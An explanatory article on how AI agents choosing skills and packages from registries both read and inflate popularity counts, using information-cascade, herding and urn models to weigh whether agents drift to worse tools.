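# Feedback loops when AI agents both use and produce popularity signals

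## How AI agents read popularity counts and add to them

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions to complete a task, such as searching the web, installing software, writing files or sending email. When an agent lacks something it needs for a task, it often searches a public catalogue and picks from the results, as a programmer would. Those catalogues display popularity signals: public records of earlier choices, such as download counts, stars, ratings and citations. Agents read these signals when they choose, and their own installs, stars and citations are then added to the counts, so some of the popularity an agent sees may come from other agents. It is disputed whether this feedback draws agents towards poor tools and sources, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026.

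### What agents install, and where they find it

A package is a bundle of code that other programs can reuse. Programmers publish JavaScript packages on npm and Python packages on PyPI, and both sites long predate AI agents. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. *How are AI Agents used?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the protocol to a universal plug, since a server wraps one capability, such as Google Calendar, and any compatible agent can then use it.

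A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, built around a text file called SKILL.md. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created the format. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, an agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill when it starts, and opens the full file when the skill looks relevant to the task. A skill with no program code can still have real effects, because the agent follows its instructions. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool" only for a single operation with a fixed interface, and treats a skill as a procedure that may call several tools. In everyday usage, "tool" also covers packages, servers and skills.

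A registry is a public catalogue where people and agents find skills and MCP servers. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. skills.sh is a directory of skills run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The Model Context Protocol project opened a central registry for MCP servers in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each ClawHub listing shows download, install and star signals next to the description, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 65,175 listings on ClawHub by June 2026. No agent will read every candidate, so it needs a shortcut, and the popularity counts are already in the listings.

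### What each count records

The counts look interchangeable on a listing page, but they measure quite different events.

Starring a GitHub repository takes a click. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* describes stars as a way to find a project again later and to show appreciation to its maintainer. Many of GitHub's rankings depend on stars, although nobody has to run the software before starring it.

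npm's 2014 post *numeric precision matters* explained that the registry counted every package file its servers delivered as a download, including files sent to automated build machines, mirror sites and robots that fetch every package for analysis. It advised readers to treat the count as a rough indicator of popularity, not as a number of users. A computer that keeps a local copy of a package usually doesn't download it again, but coding agents often work in disposable virtual machines that start empty and have to download it each time.

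Install counts can be stricter. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* page defines ClawHub's all-time install count for a skill as the number of distinct logged-in users who have reported at least one install. Uninstalling does not lower the count, so someone who tries a calendar skill and deletes it an hour later because it doesn't work properly is still included.

Unlike other popularity counts, a rating is meant to express an opinion. But sorting by "rating" on ClawHub sorts by stars, and the site has no negative equivalent of a star. A citation count includes references that dispute a paper as well as those that rely on it, and the citing author may have read only the abstract.

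In *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of software kits for building agents, Anthropic's kit has only about 3,300 GitHub stars but ranks second by downloads, with 103.8 million a month. Other packages depend on it and download it automatically. AutoGen, a rival kit, ranks third by stars, with 57,500, but thirteenth by downloads. An agent that judged popularity by stars would therefore rank the kits differently from one that used downloads.

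### The loop, with two calendar tools

Suppose two skills, A and B, both let an agent read a calendar and book meetings. A has 1,020 installs and B has 980, but B is better, and 60 of every 100 agents would choose it if all counts were hidden. An option's intrinsic appeal is the share of choices it gets when nobody sees what others chose, so B's is 60%.

*A ranking decides what the agent sees.* A user asks for a meeting next week, and the agent searches a registry for "calendar" (the sample search in OpenClaw's *ClawHub* guide, as it happens). What comes back depends on the registry. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation describes an order based mainly on how well the text matches, with downloads as a small bonus and a tie-breaker. The blogger oolong-tea-2026, in *SDO*, gives the bonus as it stood in ClawHub's source code in March 2026:

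bonus = 0.08 × ln(1 + downloads)

The logarithm shrinks large leads, so a skill with 10,000 downloads gets a bonus of 0.74 and one with 100 gets 0.37. If each install of A and B counts as one download, A's bonus is 0.554 and B's is 0.551. A skill whose short name exactly matches the search gets 1.4 for the match. A's lead therefore matters on ClawHub only when the two descriptions match the query almost equally well. The skills.sh leaderboard ranks by installs, so A appears above B there.

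*The agent chooses.* It could read both descriptions and ignore the numbers, but some agents are instructed to use them. Vercel's *find-skills*, a skill for finding other skills, tells the agent to check the leaderboard before running any search, prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs, be cautious of those with fewer than 100, and be sceptical of code from a repository with fewer than 100 stars. It also tells the agent to consider the publisher's reputation. A has 1,020 installs and B has 980, so only A meets the 1,000-install threshold. If every agent applied that rule strictly, B would stay at 980.

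When an agent installs a skill through Vercel's command-line program, the program reports the install, which is then counted. According to skills.sh's *Privacy* page, the report includes the skill, the agent and an approximate time. It doesn't include the reason for the choice, so an install adds the same amount to the count whether the agent tested two calendar skills or just took the top result.

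*The count changes the ranking* that the next agent sees. Suppose skill A has 1,020 installs and skill B, the better skill, has 980. If agents ignore the counts, 40 of every hundred install A and 60 install B. The totals are 1,060 and 1,040 after the first hundred agents and level at 1,100 after the second, and B leads from then on. If 70 of every hundred agents instead install whichever skill is ranked first, A leads by 1,090 to 1,010 after the first hundred and by 1,160 to 1,040 after the second, and B continues to fall further behind with every round.

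The starting lead and the quality of the tools are the same in both cases. The cases differ in how much the agents' choices depend on the ranking, which researchers can measure.

### Three ways agents add to the record

Agents mostly add to popularity counts as a by-product of their work. When an agent installs a skill to do a job, the count goes up whether or not anyone meant to endorse the skill. How much it goes up depends on how the registry counts. If one person runs a hundred agents under a single login and all of them install the same skill, ClawHub's install count rises by one. If the same hundred agents each fetch a package from npm on a fresh machine, the download count can rise by a hundred. skills.sh falls somewhere between, since it removes duplicates within each hour.

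Agents also add to popularity counts deliberately, by starring, voting or rating. The *bulk-github-star* skill, listed on skills.sh (2026), lets an agent star every public repository of a chosen GitHub user with one command, though it had 25 installs, too few to have much effect. With the writing-assistance package AIWG, the agent finishes a command, asks whether the user would like to star the project, and adds the star if the user agrees. It is hard to say whether that star belongs to the user or the agent, and GitHub's total does not separate them. Experimenters can study deliberate acts more cleanly than other contributions. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents recommended songs one after another, and each recommendation raised the count that later agents saw.

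Agents also write text that cites or recommends things. A research agent puts a paper in its reference list, a coding agent names a package in a new project's files, and an assistant suggests a calendar skill to its user. The sample answer in find-skills gives the recommended skill's install count, 185,000, as a reason to install it. Such text may never add to a count directly, but it can lead a person to install the skill, and it lasts if it ends up on the public web.

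### The fast loop and the slow loop

Feedback through live counts is fast. skills.sh updates its totals hourly, and ClawHub's "trending" list ranks by installs over the previous seven days, so one agent's install can affect another agent's choice the same day. In principle, this feedback is also easy to interrupt, because a registry can change what the next agent reads by hiding or correcting a count.

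A slower loop runs through training data. People and agents publish code, guides and answers that mention A. Developers train later models on public text, and those models may then suggest A without consulting a registry. Each cycle takes months or longer because it requires a new model, and correcting A's install count does not change the text already published. Agents are already producing such material. AISI detected AI assistance in 55% of the MCP servers created in January 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

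When an agent installs package A, it is hard to tell from outside whether it followed the count on the page, recognized the name from training, or both. Hashemi and colleagues used 48 newly generated songs, which greatly reduced the chance that a model already knew them. This is rarely possible with real packages, because the popular ones tend to have both high counts and a lot of text written about them.

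### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Herding means choosing an option because others chose it. It says nothing about whether doing so is sensible.

An information cascade is a narrower concept, in which each chooser rationally ignores its private signal (what it knows about the options apart from others' choices) and follows earlier choices. Later choices then add no information, however many there are.

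Cumulative advantage is the tendency of options that are ahead to gain faster because they are ahead. It existed before AI agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) cites earlier work on JavaScript frameworks and version-control systems in which adoption depended heavily on popularity and already popular options became more popular.

In a monoculture, many choosers rely on the same or similar models and so make the same errors, even if none of them copies another. If a thousand agents run on one model that misreads B's description, all of them may install A without looking at any popularity counts. The registry would then show the same lopsided totals that herding produces.

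### Four positions

1. Agents copy one another into error, because a small early lead attracts choices that have little to do with quality and those choices enlarge the lead.
2. Popularity informs agents, since earlier choosers often knew something useful, and errors get corrected as more choices come in.
3. Shared models explain the agreement, and agents built alike would pick alike even with every count hidden.
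4. Counts are too easy to fake, so the main danger comes from people who manufacture popularity, as some tried to do within days of the launch of skills.sh, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*.

These can all be partly true, to different degrees on different registries. But they lead to different predictions, and the disagreements are mostly about facts.

Suppose a registry lists two calendar tools, A and B, and A has more installs. If people account for nearly all of A's installs, agents that read the count are responding to human popularity, and there is little feedback from other agents. Hiding the counts would show whether they affect an agent's choice. If the agent still picks A, copying cannot explain the choice, but a shared model or A's quality might. If it no longer picks A, the count made the difference. When B is the better calendar, the test of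 whether the count helped is whether B closes the gap or keeps losing ground as installs accumulate. Someone who wants to push A to the top also needs to know what a thousand false installs cost, and whether they would change the ranking and the choices of agents that read it.

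## The case that agents will herd

The strongest argument for herding applies even if agents reason carefully. Economists developed it for human choosers, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave it a very simple form in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Everyone in their model reasons correctly, wants the better option and has some useful information. The group can still settle on the worse option, because each chooser sees what others did but not why. One of their examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. Because no referee judges quality perfectly, the second referee should lean towards rejection after hearing this. A third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further that way, even though the first rejection may have strongly influenced the second.

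### How a cascade starts

The two calendar skills appear on the same day, with no installs. B is better, but each agent starts out thinking either skill is equally likely to be the better one. Each agent then reads the two descriptions and gets a private signal that is right with probability p. Setting p = 0.6 matches B's intrinsic appeal of 60%. The agents choose one at a time, see every earlier install, and toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

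Agent 1 has only its own signal, so it follows that. Agent 2 sees the install and can work out agent 1's signal. If its own signal agrees, it installs the same skill. If the signals conflict, they cancel out and agent 2 tosses the coin.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 both installed A, and agent 3's own signal favours B. Agent 1's install reveals a signal for A, which cancels agent 3's signal for B. Agent 2's install is weak evidence for A, because agent 2 would certainly have installed A with a signal for A, but would also have done so half the time with a signal for B. This weak evidence is enough to break the tie, so agent 3 installs A, as it would have with the opposite signal. Agent 4 can work this out, so it learns nothing from agent 3's install and is in the same position agent 3 was in, as is every agent after it. This information cascade starts with agent 3 and, in the basic model, lasts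 forever, even if A is the worse tool.

If the first two agents choose differently, agent 2 must have had the opposite signal from agent 1. The two signals cancel, so agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1 was.

The chances for the first two agents are therefore:

- both install B: p × (p + (1 − p)/2) = p(1 + p)/2, which is 0.48 at p = 0.6
- both install A: (1 − p) × ((1 − p) + p/2) = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, which is 0.28
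- one installs each: p(1 − p), which is 0.24

A split only restarts the process. So the chance that the population ends up on B is the chance of two Bs divided by the chance of no split:

p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

At p = 0.6 this comes to 0.48/0.76, or about 63%. At p = 0.7 it is about 75%. Adding ten thousand agents would not change either figure, because once the cascade has begun, no agent's signal affects the outcome. The cascade also begins early. At p = 0.6, the chance that ten agents choose without starting one is 0.24^5, less than one in a thousand.

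A vote does far better with the same information. If 1,000 agents with p = 0.6 chose without seeing one another, the majority would favour B in all but about one case in ten billion. Even three independent agents beat the herd:

| Signal accuracy (p) | Herd settles on the better tool | Majority of 3 independent agents is right | Majority of 1,000 independent agents is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 57% | 57% | 99.9% |
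| 0.6 | 63% | 65% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 78% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 90% | over 99.9999% |

(At 0.55 the three independent agents are ahead by about one percentage point, which the rounding hides.)

Each agent does better by joining the herd. At p = 0.6, an agent that joins is right 63% of the time, against 60% if it had ignored everyone else. But later agents are worse off, because its install gives them no information. An install count records only choices, whereas Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a world in which each chooser sees earlier signals too. There, even people who choose against their own signals reveal them to others, and a long enough run of contrary signals eventually reverses the herd.

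More accurate signals make the right cascade more likely, but they also start cascades sooner, so the crowd draws on fewer signals and gains less from the added accuracy. The paper also stresses that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information. A large part of the opposing case concerns what it takes to break one.

### Banerjee's version

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion and illustrated it with two restaurants. Diners start out believing there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Of 100 diners, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The next diner's signal cancels the first one's, leaving the 51% starting belief, so she also goes to A. Because she would have chosen A with either signal, later diners learn nothing from her choice,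 and all 100 end up at A.

The formal model is less like a choice between two calendar skills and more like a search through a whole registry. There is a continuous range of options, and only one of them pays off. Each person has a signal with probability α, and a signal is right with probability β. The others have no signal at all, and nobody can tell an informed choice from a copy. People who are torn between their own signal and someone else's choice follow their own. Banerjee picked this and the other tie-breaking rules to make herding as unlikely as possible, and herding happens anyway. The chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the population, is

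(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half the people have signals and half the signals are right, this is one in three. If they had all chosen without seeing each other's choices, about a quarter of a large population would have found it.

People without a signal cause much of the harm in herding. When one of them copies an earlier choice, two people have made that choice, so the next person with a signal ignores their own signal and chooses the same thing. Banerjee calls the harm to later choosers a "herd externality". One remedy is to stop the first group of choosers from seeing anyone else's choices. If two or more of them then pick the same option from a continuous range, it must be the right one, and everyone after them can safely follow it. In a large enough population, the gain outweighs the early group's loss.

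### Counting every install as fresh evidence

An agent that understood cascades would draw little confidence from a long run of installs. At p = 0.6, a run of installs for one skill justifies a belief of 63% in that skill, whether the run is 2 installs long or 2,000. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, asked what happens if people instead treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that chooser's own information. If a hundred diners walk one after another into the same restaurant, a naive observer infers a hundred signals in its favour, where a rational observer would infer two.

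In the two-calendar model, naive agents install the same calendar that rational agents would, but they are much more confident in the choice. A naive agent that sees ten installs in a row treats them as ten independent signals, each correct with probability p = 0.6. It calculates odds of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it is 98% confident when it should be 63% confident.

Rational and naive choosers behave differently when they have more ways to express themselves. Eyster and Rabin let signals range from useless to nearly conclusive and let each person state an exact degree of belief. Rational people always reach the truth in this setting, because each stated belief sums up all the evidence so far. Naive people count early signals repeatedly. The third person counts the first signal twice, once through the first person's stated belief and once through the second's. The fourth counts it four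 times, and the tenth 256 times. In the simulations, about 11% of naive populations became fully confident of the wrong answer. The tenth person gave the truth a chance of 5% or less in 11.2% of runs with naive choosers, against 0.2% with rational ones.

This is a worse failure than a cascade. Rational choosers never lose on average by watching others, and with even starting odds they can be 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. Naive choosers can do worse than if they had seen nobody, if confident mistakes do enough harm. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) argue that earlier imitation makes much of a group's behaviour redundant as evidence, so a rational follower should imitate only a little, and that it seems too much to expect people to allow fully for this redundancy.

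Install counts look well suited to producing this error. Naive and rational choosers behave alike if each sees only the choice made just before theirs, because no information can be counted twice. An install count is close to the opposite case, since it adds up all the earlier choices. The 1,000-install rule in Vercel's find-skills treats each install as separate evidence and doesn't discount those made by agents following the same rule.

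The evidence on people is mixed. Eyster and Rabin cite an analysis of 13 experimental datasets in which participants followed their predecessors far less than they should have. They also cite a study that estimated that more participants were close to the naive type than to any other. People may copy too little overall and still give the earliest choices far too much weight.

### Cumulative advantage without any reasoning

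Once a cascade starts, every install goes to one skill, so the totals become very lopsided. A cascade is therefore very unlikely to produce totals as close as A's 1,020 and B's 980. Cumulative advantage can produce either close or lopsided totals, and it requires only that the next choice depend on the current count, whatever agents believe.

The simplest model of this feedback is the Pólya urn, which *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) traces to a 1923 paper by Eggenberger and Pólya. Each new install goes to a skill with probability equal to its current share of installs. If A and B start with one install each, A's share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If they start with 1,020 and 980, A's share will almost certainly settle between 48% and 54%, and A has about an 81% chance of being ahead in the long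 run. Early chance differences therefore persist, and those that arise while the counts are small have the largest effect.

A more general model raises the counts to a power r. If A has a installs and B has b, then the chance that the next install goes to A is

a^r / (a^r + b^r)

At r = 0 the count has no influence, and as r grows, choosers respond more sharply to a lead. If A has twice as many installs as B, its chance of getting the next install is 59% at r = 0.5, 67% at r = 1 and 80% at r = 2.

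*Below 1*, the shares drift towards equality. The model responds to a lead, but too weakly to sustain it.

*At exactly 1*, the model is the Pólya urn, and the shares settle at a random value.

*When r is above 1*, one skill eventually gets every new install and the other stops growing for good. Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, credits this result to Khanin and Khanin, who found it in a model of neuron growth. Oliveira's argument gives each skill its own clock, so that a skill with n installs waits an average of 1/n^r for the next one. The order in which the two clocks ring reproduces the model exactly. When r is above 1, the waits shrink so fast that they add up to a finite time, and a skill reaches infinitely many installs by a definite moment. One skill gets there first, and the other stays at the finite number of installs it has at that moment. When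 r is 1 or less, the waits add up to infinity, so neither skill can shut the other out.

Weak feedback can still protect a leader for a long time. Oliveira shows that the lead keeps changing hands when r is 1/2 or less, but that the first change can take extremely long if one skill starts well ahead. At r = 1/4, the number of installs needed for that change grows with the cube of the starting total, so a registry that starts with ten times the installs needs about a thousand times as many before the lead changes. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) finds that when r is above 1 and the install total is already large, a skill with a clear majority will very probably never fall much below its current share.

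These models leave out quality, so they cannot by themselves show that the worse tool wins. Suppose the formula gives A a weight of 0.4 and B a weight of 0.6, so that B gets 60% of new installs when the counts are level. At r = 0.5, B's share now settles at 69%, so popularity exaggerates a correct judgement. At r = 1, A's share shrinks towards zero whatever its starting lead. Above r = 1, A can win, but only if it starts far enough ahead. At r = 2, its share tends to grow only if it has more than 1.5 times B's installs. A lead of 1,020 to 980 is much too small, and B would almost certainly overtake A.

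The case for herding onto poor tools is strongest at launch, when install counts are tiny. If both skills start with one install each and r = 2, the clock argument gives A, the worse skill, a 31% chance of taking the whole market. The cascade model gave 37% at p = 0.6. The case also depends on agents responding more than proportionally to a lead.

Some rules for choosing respond more sharply to small leads than any moderate r does. An agent that always installs the top-ranked skill treats a lead of one install like a lead of a million. If 70 of every 100 agents install the leader, as in the earlier example, A's share approaches 70%. B never disappears, but it stays in second place even though it is better. Real registries may look more like this than like a monopoly. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) points out that monopoly in real data is usually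 weaker than the feedback model predicts, and that there is often more than one very large player.

### When adoption improves the tool

In a cascade, choosers learn about a tool from its popularity, but that popularity doesn't change the tool. The economist Brian Arthur studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. His working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which preceded his much-cited 1989 article, describes two technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Half the adopters initially prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption makes the chosen technology a little more valuable to later adopters, for instance because its makers learn from its use. Adopters arrive in random order and know exactly what each option is worth to them at the time.

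One technology's lead over the other then rises and falls at random, one step per adopter. Suppose that people who prefer B value that preference at 10 units, and each adoption improves the chosen technology by half a unit. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its improvements outweigh their preference, so they choose A too, as does everyone after them. On average, it takes 441 adopters for either technology to get more than 20 ahead. Which one does so depends on the order in which adopters happen to arrive.

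Arthur draws four conclusions. The winner may be inferior in the long run, even though each adopter chose rationally. A small subsidy for the loser does nothing once the market has tipped. Knowing everyone's preferences is not enough to predict the winner, and small early events never average out. His simplest illustration is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers have no preference for left or right. Once enough drivers happen to pick one side, the rest join them, which does not show that the side was better. This work is closely linked to urn models. In his *Foreword* to Arthur's book, Arrow singles out the nonlinear Pólya processes that Arthur went on to study with probabilists.

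Under lock-in, an agent can be right to choose the more popular tool. If A's installs bring bug reports and fixes, A may really be the better calendar skill by the time the thousandth agent arrives. The loss is the improvement B could have made with the same attention. Lock-in is also harder to undo than a cascade, because accurate information about two fixed tools can end a cascade but can't give B the improvements it missed.

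### Applying the theory to language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied the cascade model to AI agents. In each agent, a language model reads a text and reduces it to a few simple features, such as whether a comment is violent or whether a product review mentions a defect. A separate program, the Bayesian engine, combines this reading with earlier agents' actions and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action but not the reading. Under these assumptions, they prove that with probability 1, from some point on, every agent will take the same action whatever it reads. The proof still holds if each agent passes its readings on to a fixed number of successors.

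The same analysis shows when an agent will ignore its own reading. With two possible states and a sensor that is right 80% of the time, an agent's reading affects its choice only while the public belief is between 20% and 80%. With 60% accuracy, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%, so a less accurate model starts following the crowd sooner.

Their main test was to identify users who spread hate speech. In a small example, agents built on the open model Mixtral had an accuracy of 80%, and one of the two runs shown settled on the wrong verdict. A larger simulation used 40,000 annotated comments from Twitter, Reddit and Gab. The researchers built artificial users with 100 comments each. Some users were harmless, and others were hateful at one of five levels of intensity. When the agents began with a belief of 41% or more that a user was harmless, they herded on "harmless" after a few comments,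 whatever the user was really like. At a starting belief of 52%, they avoided this for only one of the five hateful types, because its comments gave stronger evidence. For calendar skills, the starting belief would be the reputation A already has when the agents arrive.

A second application more closely resembles choosing tools. The language model answered four questions about Amazon reviews, such as whether the reviewer would recommend the product, and the agents had to judge whether the product was good. Here the researchers assumed the agents would herd and studied how long to delay herding by having agents publish their readings.

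This work shows that language models can supply the kind of noisy signals that the theory requires. It is weaker evidence on whether ordinary agents copy one another, because the copying is done by a Bayesian engine that the researchers wrote themselves. An agent browsing ClawHub has no such engine. The same language model reads the descriptions, looks at the counts and makes the choice, and it might ignore the counts or give them far too much weight. Jain and Krishnamurthy also argue that off-the-shelf models behave like rational choosers with limited attention, but their evidence comes from models classifying texts on their own. Later experiments with populations of agents test directly whether agents copy one another.

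### How well the assumptions fit

Three of the assumptions fit agents on a registry quite well: agents arrive over time, they can see the counts, and they cannot see the reasons behind them. Those reasons may be even harder to recover from agents than from people, who sometimes remember why they chose something. Jain and Krishnamurthy note that a single agent can act like a sequence of different ones, because privacy rules and limited context may prevent it from seeing what it read earlier. If an agent starts each day without memory of the last, its successive sessions could herd.

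The assumption that agents choose strictly one at a time is more doubtful. skills.sh updates its totals hourly, so agents that install within the same hour cannot react to each other. If 100 agents with p = 0.6 choose between two new skills before the first update, B comes out ahead about 97% of the time. The delay unintentionally applies Banerjee's remedy, and it works for busy categories. It doesn't help a specialist skill with one install a day, because each agent usually sees the previous agent's choice.

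The models also assume that everyone wants the same thing. But one calendar skill may suit a user with a single work account, while another suits a family with five accounts. In that case, a lead for A is weaker evidence of which skill a given agent should install.

The assumption that signals are independent is perhaps the weakest. In a monoculture the agents make the same errors, so their majority vote would be worth little more than one opinion. This doesn't make the herd any more accurate, but much of the accuracy it appears to lose, the drop from over 99.9999% to 63%, may never have been available.

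Finally, nobody in the basic cascade model finds out whether a tool worked. An agent that installs A and then double-books a meeting has learned something that was not in any description. Later agents would benefit if the record showed this, but ClawHub's install count, which ignores uninstalls, doesn't show it.

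## The case that popularity informs agents and errors get corrected

In the two-calendar model, an agent that joins the herd is right slightly more often than one that relies on its own reading of the descriptions. Copying also saves the effort of gathering information, which *Stationary social learning in a changing world* lists among the main benefits of learning from others. So an agent that needs to book a meeting has good reason to start from what others installed. The dispute is about the 37% of cases in which the herd settles on A although B is better. On the optimistic view, those errors are temporary because a wrong herd rests on little evidence and someone eventually discovers the mistake.

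### How little it takes to end a cascade

A rational agent gives A only a 63% chance of being better, however long a cascade for A has run. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021; final version 2024) defines a cascade as fragile if one more public signal, no more accurate than a single agent's own, could make the next agent use its own information again. Every cascade in the basic model is fragile in this sense.

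Suppose someone publishes a comparison that favours B and is right 60% of the time. Belief in A falls from 63% to 53%. Each agent now installs whichever option its own signal favours, so installs carry information again. If the comparison is right more than 72% of the time, even agents whose own signals favour A switch to B.

The same comparison can do harm if it comes too early. If it is right 61% of the time and appears before anyone has chosen, it outweighs each agent's own signal, which is right 60% of the time. Everyone then follows the comparison, and the group is right 61% of the time instead of 63%. More generally, according to the survey, better public information makes people drop their own signals sooner, which can cancel the benefit.

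Tools also change, and even the possibility of a change can end a cascade. In the two-calendar model, agents go back to relying on their own signals once they see more than a 24% chance that new releases have made the two calendars equally likely to be the better one. If quality can shift at any time, wrong cascades still form, but each lasts only until the earlier choices are too old to be worth following. ClawHub's all-time count hides how old those choices are because it adds installs of last year's version to installs of today's, but its seven-day trending list reduces this problem.

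All this assumes that agents know how weak their evidence is. A naive agent that has seen ten installs in a row for A puts the odds on A at 58 to 1, and the 60% comparison lowers them only to 38 to 1. The survey describes a model by Bohren in which some choosers never see what others did. Their independent choices eventually lead the other choosers to the right answer, provided those choosers know roughly how common copying is. If they underestimate it, they can become certain of the wrong answer, and the herd then becomes harder to reverse as it grows.

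### When some agents have very strong evidence

Every signal in the basic model is equally weak. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, let the strength vary. Signals are bounded if the probability an agent would give B after seeing only its own signal always stays within fixed limits, such as 25% and 75%. They are unbounded if that probability can come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 100%, even if it rarely does. The group is certain to end up on the better tool if signals are unbounded, but it may not if they are bounded.

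This is because each agent multiplies the odds implied by earlier choices by the odds from its own signal. If no signal is stronger than 3 to 1, then once the earlier choices imply more than 3 to 1 for A, every later agent installs A and learning stops. If signal strength has no limit, a later agent can always receive a signal strong enough to outweigh the earlier choices, so learning continues.

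In an example from the survey, a single dissenting choice is enough to reverse the odds. Each agent's signal is a score s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if B is better and 2(1 − s) if A is. A score of s then gives odds of s to 1 − s in favour of B. Suppose earlier choices have put the odds at 99 to 1 for A, but B is better. The next agent installs B only if its score is above 0.99. The chance of that is 1.99% if B is better and 0.01% if A is, so an install of B is 199 times as likely if B is better. Anyone who sees the install should move from 99 to 1 for A to about 2 to 1 for B. Even if a longer herd had pushed the odds to a million to one for A, a single install of B would still bring them to about 2 to 1 for B.

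But that dissenter can take a very long time to arrive. In this example, every further install of A adds 2 to the odds on A (99 to 1 becomes 101 to 1), which makes the next dissent less likely. Even though B is better, there is about a 50% chance that the next 50 agents all install A, a 10% chance that the next 450 do, and a 1% chance that the next 5,000 do. The average wait is infinite here, but it can be finite under other signal distributions, depending on how common very strong signals are. According to the survey, very slow learning can be impossible to tell from no learning at all.

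A registry also hides the order of choices, which is part of what makes a dissenter persuasive. A listing with 10,000 installs for A and one for B doesn't show that B's came last. Totals alone can still be informative. The survey recounts an example by Callander and Hörner in which two tourists and a local choose between restaurants, and the local knows which one is good. If the local had chosen first, the tourists would have copied, so a two-to-one split suggests that the local ate alone. A newcomer who sees only the totals should therefore follow the minority, whereas a ranking by installs puts the majority's choice first.

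Smith and Sørensen (1996), in an earlier version of their paper, prove that some random or mistaken choices don't change what the group learns in the long run. Differing tastes are a more serious problem. If people with one work account tend to need A and families tend to need B, beliefs may settle at a point where nobody can tell from past choices which skill suits them. Both kinds of user then keep splitting between the two skills forever, even as installs accumulate.

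### When later agents can see how things turned out

Showing agents results as well as choices corrects some errors but not others. In a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer that the survey describes, tool A is worth either 1 or −1 to its user and tool B either 2 or −2. Everyone learns a tool's value as soon as one agent tries it, so a bad A is discovered at once. But if A turns out to be worth 1, no agent will try B without being more than 75% sure that it is good, because only then does B's expected value exceed 1. A 60% signal isn't enough, so the group can keep using A forever even if B is better.

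When results also depend on luck, agents can lock onto the worse tool even after trying both many times. The survey cites work by Le, Subramanian and Berry in which more accurate reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, because people stop using their own information sooner.

Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, study what happens when people see results but not the choices behind them, the reverse of an install count. An online example would be users who report that their agent now handles their calendar well but don't name the skill. If private signals are very noisy, everyone follows the same public evidence, so a reader can guess which skill they used and learn from the result. If private signals are accurate, users choose differently for reasons the reader can't see, so the report is ambiguous. Learning then fails in two broad classes of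 cases, one of which includes every case where the right choice simply makes a good result more likely. Users can avoid this ambiguity by naming the skill when they report the result.

### What a test is worth

Agents can test their options before choosing one, which Banerjee's diners could not do. A coding agent can install both calendar skills on a disposable machine, book a few trial meetings with each, and compare the results before changing the user's calendar.

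Let π be the probability that the popular tool is better, g the extra value of the better tool to the user, and c the cost of a test that always identifies it. An agent that skips the test installs the popular tool and loses g with probability 1 − π. It should therefore test when

(1 − π) × g > c

After two matching installs at p = 0.6, π is about 0.63, so a test is worth up to 37% of the gap. If the better skill would save the user $10 over its lifetime, the agent should pay up to $3.68 to find out which skill is better.

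A test that is right only with probability t is worth (t − π) × g, or nothing if t is below π. This also explains why the cascade started. An agent's own reading of the descriptions is a free test with t = 0.6, just below the 0.63 needed to change its choice. A test above that threshold can change the choice, if it is worth more than the resources it uses.

| What the agent has seen | Belief in A (π) | Value of a perfect test | Value of a 90% accurate test |
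|---|---|---|---|
| Two installs of A | 63% | 37% of the gap | 27% of the gap |
| Two installs of A, own signal favours B | 53% | 47% | 37% |
| Two installs of A, own signal favours A | 72% | 28% | 18% |
| Ten installs of A, each counted as separate evidence | 98% | 2% | nothing |

Agents that disagree with the herd have the most to gain from testing, and theirs is the information that a cascade suppresses. If one of them tests B and installs it, later agents who see the install can work out that a description alone would not have justified it. They should infer that the agent tested B and install it too, which starts a new cascade on the better tool.

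### Why testing may stop too soon

Testing is worth less to agents as they become more confident in the popular tool. If a test costs 5% of the gap, they stop testing once they are 95% sure. Mueller-Frank and Pai (2016), in *Social Learning with Costly Search*, prove that a group of this kind is certain to learn the truth in the long run if and only if search costs can be arbitrarily close to zero for some of its members. A small cost does more harm when the test is inaccurate. If the 60% signals in the two-calendar example had even a small cost, only the first agent would get one and everyone else would copy that agent, so the group would be right 60% of the time.

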